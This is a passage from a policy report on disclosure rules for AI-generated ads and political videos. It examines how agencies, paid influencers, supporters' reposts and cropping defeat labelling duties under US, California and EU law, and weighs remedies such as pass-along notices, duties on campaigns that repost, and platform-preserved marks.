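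A notice about a synthetic performer does fairly well under these decisions. It states a fact about the seller's own advertisement, few people would dispute it, and it can be as short as five words ("no human performer is depicted"). California's legislators evidently had the case law in mind when they wrote into SB 1050 that the notice is a "purely factual commercial disclosure" and that the law is necessary to prevent deception.

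A court could still ask what deception the notice prevents. If buyers of the mixer would decide the same way after learning that the presenter is synthetic, the harm looks hypothetical, as in *NIFLA*. A SAG-AFTRA official quoted by Net Influencer also praised New York's law for helping to "mitigate performance replacement", but protecting actors' jobs is a different purpose from preventing deception. Some lower courts accept other purposes. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld country-of-origin labels on meat without requiring proof that unlabelled meat deceived shoppers. A law based on materiality would not depend on courts accepting such purposes.

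A federal court struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law in January 2026, according to Recording Law's *Hawaii AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). Six months later the state enacted its advertising law, which regulates speech that the Constitution protects less than political speech.

### A creator who earns from views

Some content is commercial without being an advertisement. Suppose a creator makes realistic AI videos in which an invented home baker tests kitchen machines. One video shows a $400 mixer kneading dough so stiff that it would stall the real mixer. The manufacturer hasn't paid for the video and doesn't know about it. The video gets 300,000 views, and the platform pays the creator $600 from the revenue on ads shown with it.

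| Rule | Must the creator disclose the use of AI? |
|---|---|
| New York's law | Probably not, because the creator doesn't deal in mixers |
| California's law | Unclear. It applies to "any person", but a court would have to decide whether an unpaid recommendation is an advertisement |
| IAB framework | No, unless a brand reuses the video |
| EU guidelines | Yes, if the creator regularly earns money this way |
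| TikTok's and YouTube's rules | Yes, because the video is realistic and could mislead |

The creator also has no material connection to disclose, because no seller is involved. This makes sense as far as motive is concerned, since someone who earns from views has a reason to make videos exciting but not to favour one mixer over another.

However, the viewers' losses don't depend on the creator's motive. If one viewer in 1,000 buys the mixer because of the video, 300 people will spend a total of $120,000 on a machine that can't do what they saw, whether the manufacturer paid for the video or the creator earned nothing. Income from views shows that the creator is running something like a business and can reasonably be expected to take a few seconds to add a label. But it is a poor measure of harm, because the platform pays the same for a false demonstration of a mixer as for an AI cartoon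 about one.

The FTC's materiality test works better here than a payment trigger, because the video realistically shows the mixer doing something it can't do, and buyers care about that. A rule for creators could use the same test and treat regular income as a reason to expect compliance. Viewers would learn from the label that nobody had tested the mixer, which is more useful to know about a supposed product test than about most other videos, but they still wouldn't learn that the motor stalls.

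## How do intermediaries defeat disclosure rules?

A disclosure duty applies to someone in a particular role, such as the station, the advertiser or the deployer of an AI system. If the money or the content passes through someone in a different role, the audience may get no notice even though everyone has followed the rules. For example, a campaign in the EU that makes a fake video of a mayor must label it. But if a supporter makes the same video at home without being asked, and the campaign shares it, the EU's labelling duty covers neither of them.

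An intermediary is anyone who stands between the person who makes or pays for content and the audience, such as an agency, influencer, supporter or platform. Most are involved for ordinary reasons. Agencies know how to make advertisements, and supporters enjoy sharing jokes about the other side. A rule therefore can't assume that every intermediary is helping someone evade it.

### The promoter and the music director

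Section 317 of the US Communications Act requires broadcast stations to announce payments, but a station can't announce a payment it doesn't know about, such as one made privately to a disc jockey. In September 1960, after the payola hearings, Congress added what is now section 507, which requires the people involved to tell the station about such payments.

The FCC explains that section 507 requires anyone who pays to get something into a broadcast, and anyone who accepts the payment, to disclose it before the broadcast. Suppose a record company hires a promoter, who gives a station's music director $500 to play a song. The promoter and the music director must each tell the station, which must then announce the payment on air. If neither tells the station, both have committed a crime. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of payments to individuals connected with broadcasts* (2017) sets the maximum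 penalty for each violation at a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

Using a promoter doesn't get around this rule, because the duty to disclose applies to the payment no matter who handles it. The rule gives each side a reason to worry that the other will talk, but both gain from silence, and an outsider who hears the song can't tell that anyone paid. Section 507 applies only to broadcasting, so it doesn't cover payments to someone who posts videos on TikTok. Semafor's *California influencer disclosures offer a glimpse* compares the secret payments political campaigns now make to influencers with the payola of the 1950s.

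### Paying a person instead of a platform

A video urging people to vote for a federal candidate needs a notice if the candidate's campaign pays a platform to promote it, but not if the campaign pays an influencer to post it. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025), the FEC said when it updated its internet rules that its definitions exclude cases "where an individual is paid to create or share political content". The FTC's rules for influencers don't cover the video either, because they exempt political messages.

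In 2006, the FEC decided not to require notices from bloggers paid by campaigns. It reasoned that campaigns report their payments anyway, and that it would be unfair to ask more of bloggers than of other people who take campaign money. Campaign Legal Center replies that the reports usually list only an agency. The Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to Village Marketing Agency, which does not appear to publish a list of the influencers it works with. Even if a report named the influencer, a viewer would have to find the report on the FEC's website, possibly weeks after seeing the video.

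The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), which reprints a New York Times investigation, describes a campaign payment that passed through three intermediaries. Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California hired a firm called Group Project, which hired Gutsy Media, which paid the influencer Josh Greene $21,500 through the agency UnderCurrent. Greene has nearly 800,000 followers. Reporters could trace the payment because California requires campaigns to report what their contractors pay subcontractors. Federal campaigns have no such duty. Greene also posted videos against Senator Ed Markey's opponent, which carried no notice, and federal filings showed no payment to him for them. An outside group had paid him $3,500 for the videos, which became known when the group's spokesperson confirmed it.

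Greene said he accepts money only from candidates he would support anyway. Even if that is true, followers who think a video is a spontaneous opinion would probably weigh it differently if they knew about the payment.

Some payers are hard to identify. In June 2026 a marketing agency offered a TikTok creator in Michigan money for videos about rising costs. The creator asked who was paying and learned that it was a group called Majority Forward. The agency said in emails that the posts would carry no paid partnership label and would not mention the group. Majority Forward said that this wording only explained the FEC's rules and that it had followed them. The group doesn't reveal its donors, so viewers could not have learned whose money it was even from a label that named Majority Forward.

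Contracts can also forbid disclosure. *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole* (Weber, 2026) describes Chorus, a Democratic-aligned group that offered influencers $8,000 a month and barred them from revealing that it paid them. Weber considers this legal under the current rules.

Campaigns also split the work among many small accounts. The investigation found at least 87 people registered with the company SideShift who had posted about candidates. They had made videos backing Steyer or a Senate candidate in Michigan, or shared clips of a Senate candidate in Texas. Most of their posts didn't mention payment. One creator, who lives in Missouri, complained about the cost of living "here in Michigan" on one account and talked about affordability in Wisconsin on another. Splitting the work could also keep every account below an audience threshold.

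### Videos by Spencer Pratt's supporters

AI content can pass from supporters to campaigns without payment. In 2024 a network of Trump supporters called the Dilley Meme Team made AI-generated videos and pictures, which the Trump campaign often reshared. According to Weber, the campaign gave the group gifts, press credentials and behind-the-scenes footage, but apparently no cash. A rule triggered by payment would miss this arrangement unless it counted gifts and access as payment, as Weber proposes.

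The 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race is a clearer test. Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, ran against the incumbent, Karen Bass. In one AI video, made by the filmmaker Charlie Curran, Pratt is Batman, Bass is the Joker and the city is burning. Pratt reposted it to more than a million followers. The video had more than five million views on X, according to *These Strange A.I. Videos Boosted Spencer Pratt's Campaign* (Schneid, 2026). TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake* reports that the campaign said it had not commissioned the video. But the campaign did not directly answer whether it had coordinated any of the videos with outside creators, according to the Miami Herald's *Batman, AI and the LA race* (2026).

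No federal rule required a label, and federal campaign law doesn't cover mayoral races anyway. California's AB 2355 requires one on some AI advertisements, but only if a political committee "creates, originally publishes, or originally distributes" them (AGORA, *California AB 2355 (2024), Section 8*). The law also covers media made entirely with AI only if it is likely to seem authentic to a reasonable person, and the Batman video is not. Pratt's campaign could therefore probably have made the video itself without labeling it.

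Another of Curran's videos, less fantastical, shows Bass walking past burning streets and a homeless encampment while listing her accomplishments. A political scientist quoted in the Miami Herald called it "shot like a satire", but a viewer who saw only a few seconds might be less sure. The table shows who would have to label a realistic video of this kind under California's law, and under the EU's rules if the election were in Europe.

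| Who | EU's AI Act, as the Commission reads it | California's AB 2355 |
|---|---|---|
| A private supporter who makes and posts it | No, because the use is personal | No, because the supporter is not a committee |
| A filmmaker who makes it professionally | Yes, but a discreet notice is enough if it is evidently satire | No, unless the filmmaker counts as a committee |
| A campaign that tells a supporter to make it | Yes, if the supporter acts on its behalf | Yes, if the campaign thereby creates the video or is the first to distribute it |
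| A campaign that orders it from an agency and leaves the method to the agency | No, the agency must label it | Yes, if the campaign publishes it first |
| A candidate who reposts it | No | Probably not, because someone else distributed it first |
| The platform that shows it | No | No |

The EU's disclosure duty depends on who used the AI, so a campaign that orders a video from an agency passes the duty to the agency. California's depends on who published the video first, so there the campaign keeps the duty. A campaign that reposts a private supporter's video avoids both laws. Wendy Carrillo, who wrote AB 2355 and supported Bass, called this a loophole that the state should close. According to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *Political advertisements* (2024), the first version of the bill applied to any "person, political committee, or other entity". That version would therefore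 have covered Curran, but not Pratt's repost.

A second California law, AB 972, partly closes the gap. It covers anyone who distributes deceptive media about a candidate within 60 days of an election, so it can apply to a repost. But it requires actual malice and an intent to injure the candidate or deceive voters, and it exempts satire. It might cover a rival who knowingly reposted the fake announcement about the swimming pool. It probably wouldn't cover Pratt, who suggested on CNN that he reposts a lot of supporters' material without necessarily reviewing every clip in detail.

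The EU's rules might even apply to Curran in Los Angeles. The European Commission says they cover a deployer outside the EU who foresees that people in the EU will see the result, and it gives posting a deep fake on the open internet as an example. The rules would still apply only if Curran were acting professionally, and a European regulator would be unlikely to choose an American city election as its first case.

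### What the agency's client can do

It is reasonable for the EU to put the disclosure duty on an agency that decides how to use AI, because the agency knows how it made the advertisement. A company can't avoid the duty by calling its own designers freelancers, since people who work under its responsibility and control count as part of the company.

The agency must label the video, but after delivery the client decides where to show it, how to trim it and what to write underneath. Cropping out the label doesn't make the client a deployer, because its staff still haven't used an AI system. The Commission expects the agency to take proportionate measures to keep the label visible, such as putting conditions in its contracts, but an agency may be reluctant to enforce those conditions against a customer it hopes to keep.

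The Commission "strongly" encourages broadcasters and platforms that only carry other people's content to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act doesn't oblige them to.

### Labels lost on the way

Labels also disappear when nobody is trying to hide anything. Suppose the rival campaign's agency puts "AI GENERATED" in the bottom right-hand corner of a widescreen video of the mayor, and a supporter crops the video to fit an upright phone screen. A full-height crop keeps only about 32% of the original width, so centring it on the mayor's face cuts off the label. If the label appears only in the first three seconds, a clip from the middle of the video won't include it either.

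Campaigns now routinely cut footage into clips. *Spencer Pratt is 'winning the internet'* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Pratt's campaign used freelance "clippers" to turn footage of the candidate into short posts. Their job is to keep the most striking seconds, which rarely include a disclosure notice.

A label that the platform adds around the video is the easiest to lose. The Commission lets deployers meet their disclosure duty with a very large platform's labelling tool, but only for the copy on that platform. If someone downloads the video and uploads it elsewhere, the new copy won't have the label. According to PPC Land, the EU's voluntary code expects signatories to embed the label in the content itself, with limited exceptions, so that it stays on when people reshare or clip the content. In a video, the label should appear at the beginning and again, at least after interruptions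 such as advertising breaks. This helps people who join late, but not people who see a 15-second extract with no break in it.

A label near the middle of the picture throughout the video would survive nearly all of this. It would also spoil the video, which is acceptable for a fake press conference but a serious drawback for an AI-voiced translation of the mayor's real speech. People who want to deceive can still remove labels and marks, and better placement only makes that harder.

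### Telling the next person in the chain

One remedy, based on Section 507, would be to require anyone who makes content with AI for someone else to say so on delivery, and to require each recipient to pass this on until it reaches the publisher. An agency could comply by adding one line to the delivery note. The rule would also stop a mixer manufacturer from claiming, under New York's law, that it didn't know a presenter was synthetic.

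However, the information has to be passed on at every step. If each firm in a chain does this nine times out of ten, the information gets through four steps only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the money in Greene's case changed hands four times. A supporter who posts a video publicly doesn't deliver it to anyone, so this remedy would not have helped with the Pratt videos.

Contracts can pass on the duty to disclose as well as the information. Steyer's campaign said its contracts with all outside content firms required them to disclose payments, and that this met its legal obligations. It also said it didn't review posts in advance, according to The Almanac. The newspaper describes a TikTok video with no disclosure from an account with a million followers. The agency for an influencer who posted for Katie Porter, another candidate for governor, said nobody had asked it to oversee disclosure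 or given it instructions.

TikTok's rules made disclosure harder in that race. The platform bans paid political content. An influencer whom Porter's campaign paid $22,000 said they had agreed to disclose the payment in the comments because TikTok was less likely to notice it there and remove the post. In seven cases, reporters found such notices only in a hidden section for comments that TikTok had flagged as possibly offensive. Banning a kind of content gives people who post it anyway a reason not to label it, and a ban on political deepfakes could have the same effect.

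Legislators can strengthen contracts by requiring campaigns to tell people about the duty to disclose. California already does this for paid influencers, according to the Miami Herald. The U.S. House of Representatives' *PAID Act* (2026), a federal bill, would make a political committee notify "the person to whom the disbursement is made". If the committee pays an agency, it would have to notify only the agency, and the influencer three steps further on might not be told. Mark Takano, who introduced the bill, has acknowledged that layers of vendors are a possible loophole.

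Penalties determine how carefully a campaign checks for disclosure. *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters* (Austin, 2026) reports that California's regulator can currently only ask a court to order an influencer to disclose, which can take months. KALW's *Bill to strengthen penalties against social media influencers advances* (2026) reports that the state's legislature passed a bill with stronger penalties for influencers in August 2026. Austin describes a proposal to let the regulator fine both influencers and the committees that pay them up to $5,000 per violation. One small creator objected that people like him would struggle to pay for a lawyer. Greene received $300 from one congressional campaign, so a $5,000 fine would be almost 17 times his payment. Fining the committee first would be fairer, because it chose the chain of firms and can withhold payment until the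 disclosure is posted.

### A duty to label what a campaign reposts

None of these measures applies to a candidate who finds an unlabelled AI video and shares it. To reach that candidate, disclosure rules would have to cover republishing. In California, deleting the word "originally" from AB 2355 would nearly achieve this, because a committee would then have to label any realistic AI advertisement it distributed, whoever had made it.

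The FTC already takes this approach to businesses, such as the clinic that reposts the tennis player's praise, and the same reasoning applies to campaigns. When the rival campaign reposts a fake of the mayor, it uses the fake to win votes and shows it to a new audience. Adding "AI-generated" to the repost takes a few seconds.

Courts would probably object if the duty covered everyone. California's AB 2839, which a federal court struck down, let people sue whoever had "distributed or republished" deceptive election material. But when the court first suspended the law, it wrote that sufficiently narrow labelling requirements could be constitutional, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Elections* (2025). A duty limited to campaigns and businesses, with an exemption for satire, would have a better chance of surviving in court and would leave private people free to share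 what they like.

A legislator would then have to decide what the campaign must know before the duty applies. If the duty covered only videos that a campaign knew were AI-generated, a candidate who reposted everything without checking would be safer than one who checked. Broadcasters face a stricter standard and must use reasonable diligence to find out who is behind a political advertisement. A similar rule could require a campaign to ask the maker whether the video is AI-generated, look for an existing label and run a free detector. If these checks found nothing, the campaign could have a day to add a label after someone showed it that the video was AI-generated. Rivals would often send such notices, and some would be wrong, as the complaints in Oregon suggest.

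Under this duty, a campaign that shares dozens of supporters' posts a day would have to check each one. A cautious campaign might share none, and volunteers would then lose an audience for honest work. The duty would also miss some of the largest audiences. Michigan Public reports that Elon Musk, who owns X and has 240 million followers there, repeatedly reshared Pratt's content. A duty on campaigns would not cover Musk, and a rule that covered him as an individual would have to cover other private users too, or use an audience threshold.

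### Marks that platforms keep

A platform can help without working out who is responsible for labeling the content. If the mayor video arrives with a machine-readable mark, the platform can keep the mark and show a notice based on it, whether the person posting is a supporter, the campaign or Musk. This is mostly one-time engineering work, and the method doesn't depend on anyone in the chain being honest or well informed.

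This works only if the mark survives and the platform reads it. The audit that found labels on only a third of deepfakes suggests that platforms often fail to apply them. Some systems also let only the person at the start of the chain decide whether to label content. In July 2026 Google gave advertisers a setting for labelling AI content in five of its advertising products, but PPC Land reports that websites showing the ads through its AdSense service have no such setting. A local news site that recognised the mayor video as fake could block the ad, but couldn't use Google's setting to add the missing label.

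Fingerprinting could restore labels that people lost by accident. Once the platform had a labelled copy of the mayor video, it could label every matching upload, including many cropped or clipped copies. But if it wrongly labelled a real recording of the mayor, it would also mislabel the copies other accounts shared, so when one uploader won an appeal, the platform would have to remove the label from every copy.
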